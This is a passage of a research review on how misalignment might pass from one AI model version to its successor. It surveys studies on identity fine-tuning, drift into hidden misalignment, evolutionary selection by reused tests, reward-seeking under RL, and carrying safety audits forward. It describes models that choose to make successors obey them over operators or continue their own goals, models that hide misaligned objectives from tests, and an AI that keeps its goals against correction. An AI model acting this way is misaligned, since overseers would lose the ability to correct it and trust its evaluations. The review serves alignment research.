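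In both studies, the documents affected answers to questions like those in the documents, but the studies differed in how much of the effect survived later training. One possible explanation is that OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of documents, while Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion on a model that was probably smaller. OpenAI's reinforcement learning may also have overwritten more of the effect than the milder training in the other study. Timing is a less likely explanation, because Tice and colleagues obtained most of the benefit even when they added documents only in the last tenth of training. They measured misalignment with multiple-choice questions, so their results give little reason to expect an effect on agents.

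Neither experiment tested the influence of a particular predecessor, because the documents described AI systems in general. Forethought suggests that text about a named model, such as Claude, could affect later models of that name more strongly. To test this, researchers could invent a named model with an unusual habit, add documents about it to the training data, and see whether a new model given that name acquires the habit.

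### When the predecessor configures its successor

A predecessor that helps build its successor might deliberately pass on its objectives, but it would have less reason to if it expected the successor to share them anyway. *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) studied how models would choose if asked, and whether the choice depends on what a model takes itself to be.

Researchers made five variants of each of five open models, fine-tuning each variant on 1,200 short dialogues about identity. One variant of each model learned that "I" refers to its family of models, including successors. The others learned that it refers to their goal, their stable preferences, their exact parameters or the process currently running. The researchers used another model to check that the dialogues stated no preferences, intentions or value judgments.

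In the main scenario, the model has developed a much more capable successor that has no objectives yet, and the model will be retired once the successor is in use. The model can train the successor as its own continuation, as a separate system that obeys the model over the operator, or as a separate system that follows the operator. The table shows the average choices.

| "I" refers to | Continuation | Obeys the model | Follows the operator |
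|---|---|---|---|
| No identity training | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Exact parameters | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| Running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Model family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

Fine-tuning mainly changed the choice when the successor could count as the same "self" under the definition the model had learned. For example, a new system could qualify if the definition was based on the predecessor's goal, but not if it was based on its exact parameters. It is therefore unlikely that fine-tuning had just made the models more self-interested in general.

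The 96% figure depends on the options offered. In another scenario, the untrained models had to decide whether the successor would have their own preferences or different ones, and could not leave the decision to the operator. They chose their own in 98% of responses. They may care what their successors prefer, or they may have seen no reason to change a working configuration. One of the five models, gpt-oss-120b, often refused to choose, and the percentages exclude its refusals.

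These choices show that a few statements about identity can change what a model says it would do, and the comparison with untrained models makes it fairly clear that the statements caused the change. They don't show that a model would act this way if it controlled a real training run. The scenario offered continuation as an option, so choosing it required no initiative, concealment or technical skill. The models also had no tools, and Hao and Ho trained each variant only once. Still, the stated choices may be informative, because configuring a successor is a decision, and the preference surveys predicted models' recommendations much better than they predicted effort. A useful next experiment would give a model a small but real training job and check whether the data it selects match its stated choice.

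### Reused specifications

Developers also carry objectives forward themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and both present them as provisional. OpenAI writes its Model Spec for models up to three months ahead. Forethought argues that such specifications will nevertheless last because they are hard to change. A developer has to negotiate a new specification with its lawyers, engineers and leadership, and may have built its training methods around the old one. The old specification has also been used in billions of conversations, so its faults are better known than a replacement's would be.

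People outside the company also make it harder to change objectives from one model to the next. Users objected when OpenAI tried to withdraw GPT-4o, and businesses build software that assumes a model will refuse certain requests. If the public knows that models are politically impartial, a company or government that wants a biased one will find it harder to make the change unnoticed.

Forethought is most concerned about a period in which AI systems improve very quickly by developing their own successors. The people in charge would have many urgent decisions to make, and might keep the existing specification as a safe default. A system far more capable than any person could then be following rules its developers wrote for a much weaker one.

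Forethought considers these mechanisms plausible but has not measured any of them. It acknowledges that a developer can usually remove a narrow, visible habit by training against it, and that users can't be attached to behaviour in settings where nobody yet uses AI. Reusing a specification makes only the intended objectives of two versions alike, because the versions can fall short of the specification in different ways.

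### Selection by reused tests

Developers also use test scores to choose which models to build on, so a fault that the tests miss may persist. Eicher (2026) explored this in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, with a simulation that uses ideas from evolutionary biology and involves no language models.

Each simulated model is a set of beliefs. Each belief has one number for its effect on test scores and another for its true value to the world. A belief is deceptive if it raises scores but does harm. Models with higher scores leave more descendants, which are exact copies of their parents except in some versions of the simulation, where random new beliefs replace a few of the old ones.

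In the simplest version, the two numbers follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ. The expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is then

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

which is 25% if the test is unrelated to true value, about 17% if ρ is 0.5, and zero if ρ is 1. With ρ at zero, selection raised the share from 25% to about 35%, because it removed beliefs that lowered scores and kept harmful ones that raised them.

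Eicher then drew the beliefs from three clusters. Benign and deceptive beliefs raised scores equally on average, while neutral ones raised them less. Selection therefore replaced neutral beliefs with a mixture of benign and deceptive ones. When 10% of the initial beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, 32% of the final ones were deceptive. The true increase was smaller than these figures suggest, because the neutral cluster also contained some harmful beliefs that raised scores.

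Updating the test questions alone did not help, and it slightly lowered the models' true value. The best result came from combining new questions with random variation and a test that tracked true value more closely over time. This lowered the deceptive share by about 9 percentage points without reducing scores.

The simulation assumes that beliefs are separate, that their effects add up, and that all evaluators judge alike. It also assumes a population of competing models, whereas a developer may build one successor at a time and train it against known faults. Its percentages are therefore not forecasts for real systems. The general point requires fewer assumptions. If a test can't distinguish a good trait from a harmful one, selecting models by their scores on it won't remove the harmful trait.

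### What each route can carry

The routes differ in how specific an objective they can transmit, and in whether fresh pretraining interrupts them.

| Route | What it can carry | Effect of fresh pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited parameters | Specific objectives and general tendencies | Removes it |
| Predecessor's outputs | Specific preferences, and broad misalignment | Greatly weakens transfer through numbers, but less so through language or token probabilities |
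| Text about AI | General expectations about how AI systems behave | Gives the text a new chance to act |
| Predecessor's decisions | A specific objective, if the predecessor has enough control | Little direct effect |
| Reused specification | The developer's intended objective | Little direct effect |
| Reused tests | Any trait that scores well | Removes inherited traits, but the same blind spots remain |

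If a developer suspects its current model has a hidden objective, pretraining the next model from scratch would reduce the risk of passing that objective on, but less so if the developer then trained the new model on the old one's answers. Using answers from another developer's model instead would reduce that risk, though that model might have hidden objectives of its own.

The route also affects what similar behaviour in two versions implies. When the similarity comes from training one version on the other's outputs, a hidden fault could have been transferred with the visible habits. But if two versions behave alike because their developer trained both to the same specification, their similarity is no evidence that the second would share a fault the specification forbids.

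## Forecasting misalignment from one version to the next

Developers study their current model partly to judge what the next one will be like. To turn what they learn into a forecast, they need to know how strongly misalignment in one version predicts misalignment in the next. They can't get this directly from a measured similarity between the two objectives.

### A two-version forecast

Suppose, for illustration, that a predecessor and its successor each have a 10% chance of being misaligned, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two events. If the events were independent, both models would be misaligned in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. The correlation adds 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 4.5 percentage points, for a total of 5.5%. The successor's chance of being misaligned is therefore 5.5 / 10 = 55% if its predecessor is misaligned and (10 − 5.5) / 90 = 5% if its predecessor is aligned. The numbers would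 be the same if a fair coin toss decided whether the successor copied its predecessor's status or started afresh with a 10% chance of being misaligned.

| Correlation | Successor's chance if the predecessor is misaligned | Successor's chance if the predecessor is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 28% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 82% | 2% |

Learning that the predecessor is misaligned changes the forecast much more than learning that it is aligned, because misalignment was unlikely to begin with. An aligned predecessor may also not offset a general rise in risk. If the successor's greater capability gives it a 20% chance of misalignment before we consider the predecessor, learning that the predecessor is aligned lowers that to 13% at the same correlation of 0.5, which is still above the predecessor's initial 10%.

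This forecast uses the correlation between whether the predecessor is misaligned and whether the successor is, which evaluators have to estimate separately from the correlation between the models' utilities. A successor that differed from its predecessor only in its preferences about shutdown could have very similar utilities overall and still be misaligned when the predecessor was not. Two models with quite different preferences could both be misaligned because their developer trained them with the same flawed grader.

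Researchers can calculate a correlation in utilities from a single pair of models, because the survey covers many outcomes, but to calculate the correlation in misalignment they need many pairs whose alignment is known. With 100 pairs and the rates above, only about ten predecessors would be misaligned, so the estimate of 55% would have a 95% interval of roughly 25% to 85%. Nobody reliably knows whether that many released models are aligned. Researchers could create 100 pairs of small models with planted faults, but those faults may not persist as often as faults that emerge in ordinary training.

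The correlation also depends on what developers know, because they train against the faults they find. A known fault may therefore be less likely to recur than an unknown one. If so, the 55% figure would apply best when nobody had noticed the predecessor's misalignment, and forecasters would then not know to use it.

### Small changes over several generations

Forecasts further ahead depend on how changes add up. Suppose the Pearson distance between each version's utilities and the next version's, √((1 − ρ)/2), is always 0.1, which corresponds to a correlation ρ of 0.98. If each change is independent of the earlier ones, the correlations multiply, so the correlation between the original version's utilities and those of the version five generations later is 0.98⁵, or about 0.90.

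The changes might instead all go in the same direction. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the first version and the last can't exceed 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so ρ is at least 0.5. The true worst case is slightly better. If each version's standardised utilities are treated as a vector, ρ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A distance of 0.1 is an angle of about 11.5°, so five changes in the same direction add up to about 57°, which gives a ρ of 0.54. A sixth would take ρ below 0.5, whereas independent changes would need about 35 generations.

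Evaluators can't distinguish these cases by comparing each version only with the one before, so they need to keep the oldest version and compare the newest with it directly. This also helps them detect changes too small to notice one at a time. Kaplan's test could reliably detect only falls of at least 8 to 11 points in Llama's score on self-interest. Five successive falls of 5 points would probably each go unnoticed, but the total fall of 25 points would be obvious.

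When each version can inherit misalignment from the one before, a series of versions can be less likely to include a misaligned one but more likely to be misaligned throughout. Suppose five successive versions each have a 10% chance of being misaligned, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours, and each version's status depends only on the one before. The chance that at least one is misaligned is 27%, compared with 41% if they were independent, while the chance that all five are misaligned is 0.9%, compared with 0.001%.

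### Whether drift favours hidden misalignment

In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal give a reason why successive changes might all go in the same direction. They consider the hypothesis that an aligned AI system will become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for good scores on a fixed set of imperfect tests. The modifications could be rounds of training or memories an agent accumulates as it works.

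Only a narrow range of configurations will behave as a specification requires, so a random change is more likely to move a system out of that range than into it. Developers correct the departures they notice, but the ones their tests miss can remain. Suppose that 2% of aligned models become misaligned at each update, and that tests catch nine in ten of these, which developers then repair. The other 0.2% go undetected at each update, so after 100 updates about 18% of the models are misaligned without anyone knowing.

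Clymer and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument, which is that hidden misalignment is a narrow range too. A model has to have the wrong objective and also conceal it from every test. For drift to favour this outcome, there must be some asymmetry between hidden misalignment and alignment. The counting argument offers one: many more objectives are compatible with appearing aligned than with being aligned. Clymer and colleagues divide it into three claims about a network's possible parameter settings:

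- Settings that produce hidden misalignment and score as well as aligned ones take up far more of the space.
- Training can move from aligned settings to misaligned ones without passing through settings that score badly.
- After many steps, training tends to end up in the larger regions, wherever it started.

They know of no experiment that has tested any of these claims. The argument also seems to imply, wrongly, that trained networks will usually do badly on new data, since a large network could fit its training data in far more ways that fail on new data than in ways that succeed. Training evidently favours some solutions over others, so counting the possible objectives doesn't show which one it will produce. A defender could reply that the claims are about the size of regions, and that a few simple misaligned objectives might fill a large region. That may be true, but someone would have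 to measure the regions to find out.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Clymer and colleagues cite findings that fine-tuning on harmless data can undo safety training, and that training a model against a lie detector makes the detector less effective. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero's written reasoning appears mostly benign, even though the model had no training in honesty or harmlessness. Most of the misalignment Clymer and colleagues have seen resembles characters in the training text or behaviour that training rewarded. They conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents but could still be true of more powerful ones. Similarly, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), judges most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones.

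Clymer and colleagues also built two toy models to study how fast drift might happen. In the first, each of 10,000 agents has its own probability of drifting, and any misalignment is either detectable or undetectable. The simulation removes detectably misaligned agents and replaces them with aligned agents that copy their traits from the current population. The share of aligned agents fell only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, because fast drifters were detected and removed early, leaving slower ones. When slow drifters were rare at the start, far more undetectable misalignment built up before the drift slowed.

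The second toy model trains a system to be capable and to look aligned to a detector. Each time the detector raises an alarm, training makes the system a little more aligned and the detector a little less accurate. False alarms reduce the detector's accuracy even when nothing is pushing the system towards misalignment. In a real network, weakening a detector might also damage abilities that rely on the same internal representations, which would slow the detector's decline.

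The hypothesis applies most directly to a long series of updates to one model. When each release is pretrained from scratch, the closest equivalent is selection by tests that are reused from one release to the next.

### Whether misaligned versions would share goals

Two versions can both be misaligned but have different goals. This matters because a misaligned model that expects its successors to share its goals has a reason to behave well and leave pursuing those goals to them.

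One reason to expect a new system to share its predecessor's goals is that the developer's training methods have already produced those goals, and similar methods may do so again. This argument is more convincing for a goal like gaining resources, which many training runs might lead to because resources are useful for almost any purpose. An accidental fixation on one typeface would be much less likely to recur.

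A misaligned model might also try to give its successor its own goals. But the developer has just failed to give a model the intended goals, and the model would face the same problem while working in secret, with fewer chances to check the results. So even if training tends to produce the same goal in successive versions, that isn't evidence that a model could pass on whatever goal it chose.

Similar objectives don't lead to cooperation if each model cares only about itself. Suppose two versions each want a computing cluster for their own use, and both are surveyed on three outcomes: "you get the cluster", "another system gets it" and "nobody gets it". Both assign these utilities of 1, 0 and 0, so the correlation between their utilities is 1. If the outcomes are instead that the old model, the new model or nobody gets the cluster, the old model's utilities are 1, 0 and 0 and the new model's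 are 0, 1 and 0, so the correlation is −0.5.

The two versions are equally misaligned, but they are rivals, and a survey that addresses each model as "you" would not reveal that rivalry. The survey's results might also depend on what a model counts as "you". In Hao and Ho's experiment, models that had learned to identify with their whole model family were much more willing to configure a successor as their own continuation.

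### Whether an AI would want a more capable successor

An AI system might prefer not to build a successor if it can't be sure of the successor's goals. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that more capable AI threatens less capable AI for the same reasons that it threatens people. He writes of AI systems' fears and reasons but notes that these words can be metaphors for how the systems act.

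In Salib's main example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a more capable AI to collect steel, and the new system starts dismantling its builder's hardware for the metal. Giving the successor a copy of the builder's objective may not help. If the builder's objective counts only the clips it makes itself, the successor's copy will count only the successor's clips, and the two will compete for materials. The builder could instead have the successor maximise the same score, stored in one place. But training may have given the builder a goal other than maximising that score, as it did the CoinRun agent. The builder would then have to find its real goal in its own parameters before passing it on.

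Salib argues that a system's behaviour will depend on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning the improved version. A system that can improve itself but can't recognise the danger may go ahead anyway, while one that can align the improved version may go ahead safely. Salib expects many systems to recognise the danger before they can align their successors, since people of ordinary intelligence understand the problem and experts still find alignment hard. Progress would therefore pause at roughly human level if the decision were left to AI systems.

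Critics reply that many improvements pose little threat to a system's goals. A system could run on faster chips, use better tools, or make temporary copies that delete themselves after a task. Salib, replying on the AI Alignment Forum as petersalib, agreed that the argument covers only changes that might alter a system's goals in unplanned ways, and suggested that safer changes are less likely to transform its capabilities.

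Another suggestion is for a system to change itself in small steps and restore a backup if its goals shift. Salib answers that the changed system would want to keep its new goals. An unmodified copy could keep control of the backup, but it would have to notice the shift in goals and be able to overrule a more capable version of itself.

Competition is a further difficulty. If 99 out of 100 systems decline to build a successor but the last one doesn't care what its successor wants, it will build one. Salib thinks AI systems may be better than people at cooperating to prevent such races, and cites work in algorithmic game theory. The cooperating systems would still need a way to stop one that refused to cooperate.

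The argument is weakest when the developer will replace the system anyway, and current models don't decide whether their developers replace them. Suppose a system expects to achieve 30% of what it wants if nothing replaces it, 90% if a successor with the same goals takes over, and nothing if the successor has different goals. It gains by building a successor only if the chance of shared goals is above one third. But if its developer will build a successor in any case, with a 5% chance of shared goals, the system gains by helping whenever its help would raise that chance above 5%.

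Claude already writes most of the code that Anthropic merges. This is weak evidence for or against Salib's argument, since a model can write code because a user asked for it, without having any preference about its successors.

### Which traits training favours

Another way to forecast a successor's traits is to study how training makes traits more or less common. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) explains why Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has made this work its first priority and evaluations its second. Apollo still finds evaluations useful for generating hypotheses, but states that they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

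Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning (RL). Teun van der Weij and colleagues, who wrote the paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, want measurements that can test the mostly qualitative arguments about these pressures. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

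A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a strategy's weight grows by 1% each time it earns a reward. A habit that works on only one kind of task starts with 1,000 times the weight of reward-seeking, which works on every kind. After 1,000 rewards on one kind of task, both have grown by the same factor, so the habit still has 1,000 times the weight. If the 1,000 rewards are instead spread evenly over ten kinds of task, each with its own habit, each habit earns only 100 rewards and grows by a factor of 2.7. Reward-seeking earns all 1,000, grows by a factor of about 21,000, and ends with nearly eight times the weight of each habit.

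*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed toy model. However rare reward-seeking is at the start, enough variety in training can make it dominant. Making reward-seeking ten times rarer initially multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

This kind of theory can predict a change that a comparison of existing versions would miss. If a developer plans to train the next model on a much wider range of tasks, reward-seeking should become more likely even if the last two versions behaved alike. Reward-seeking grew during one training run of o3, which is consistent with this prediction, but Højmark and colleagues did not vary the range of tasks, so the result doesn't test it. To test it directly, researchers could train copies of one model for the same number of steps, some on a narrow set of tasks and others on a wide set, then compare their grader gaps.

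Some aspects of training are already predictable within a single run. Yuchen et al. found in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* that the main part of the change in a model's parameters grows linearly during RL. By extrapolating from an early stage, they sped up training by as much as 2.5 times while keeping more than 96% of the model's reasoning performance. This is encouraging for comparisons between checkpoints, but it is little evidence about a successor with a new starting point and new training data. A model that keeps nearly all of its reasoning performance could also still have different values.

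### How long findings about a model last

Even when a successor is better overall, it is hard to predict where it will be worse. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied questions that an older model answered correctly and its successor got wrong. Their main analysis covered five updates to small open models, such as the change from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. On one set of programming problems, they analysed between 121 and 296 correct solutions from each older model, and each successor got between 17 and 40 of those problems wrong.

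Sheng and Lu looked for signals that could identify these losses without access to the right answers. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, adding a measure of how much the update had changed the probabilities of the words in an answer often helped. No signal was best for every update, and combining several rarely beat the best one. The test covered errors of competence, and nobody has repeated it for changes in values. But if the size of a change is an unreliable guide to where a model will make new mistakes, an overall similarity score is unlikely to show where it will start to misbehave.

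Published findings also go out of date. In a Stanford study of 50 findings about language models, 44% no longer held in newer models. If the 50 were a random sample of such findings, the true share could be from about 30% to 58%. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) argues that claims expire at different rates. A ranking of models by capability may be wrong after one release, while a finding about whether students trust AI may hold for much longer.

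Many studies describe models that are already old when the study is published. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median tested model was 474 days old at online publication. In 2026, 69% of the publications tested models that were at least a year old. An evaluator who relies on published research about language models may therefore be forecasting across several releases instead of one.

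### Carrying a safety assessment forward

Developers nevertheless use assessments of earlier models as evidence about new ones, as Anthropic does in its 2026 Risk Report and its system card for Opus 5. The two-version forecast shows how much such evidence is worth. If both models start with a chance p of being misaligned, and an assessment changes the predecessor's chance to q, the successor's chance becomes

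p + r(q − p)

where r is the correlation in misalignment. The successor's forecast therefore moves by a fraction r of the change in the predecessor's.

Suppose p is 10%, r is 0.5, and an audit detects 80% of misaligned models and never raises a false alarm. A predecessor that passes has a 2.2% chance of being misaligned, and its successor then has a 6.1% chance. If the successor also passes the audit, its chance falls to 1.3%, compared with 2.2% if there had been no predecessor. The old audit is therefore useful alongside a new one, but it is a poor replacement for it. The 1.3% figure also assumes that the two audits fail independently. If the first audit missed a fault because its scenarios were unrealistic, the second would probably miss it too.

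An old audit becomes even less useful with each new generation. If nobody audited the third version and its developer relied only on the audit of the first, that version would have an 8.0% chance of being misaligned, not much lower than the original 10%.

Misalignment is likely to be most strongly correlated between versions that share parameters. Evidence about the dispositions of Mythos 5.2, for example, applies directly to Fable 5.2, which differs only in its safeguards. A lightly fine-tuned successor needs new tests of whatever the fine-tuning might have changed. The old evidence is much weaker for a newly pretrained successor if the developer has changed the training methods or greatly increased the model's capabilities.

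Whether an old safety assessment applies to a new model also depends on why evaluators judged the predecessor safe. If it rarely tried to cause harm, the conclusion may carry over, but if it was not capable enough to cause serious harm, that is not evidence that a more capable successor is safe. Anthropic's conditions for extending its Opus 4 argument sensibly covered both capabilities and risk profile.

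Average similarity is especially weak evidence about rare, high-stakes situations. Suppose such situations make up one conversation in 10,000. A successor could behave dangerously in every one of them and still match its predecessor in 99.99% of conversations. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including a high-stakes case.

If the successor misbehaves in only 1% of high-stakes situations, an evaluator needs to see about 300 of them for a 95% chance of observing the problem at least once. Finding that many by random sampling would take about three million conversations. Creating 300 test scenarios takes far fewer resources, but evaluation awareness could distort the results.
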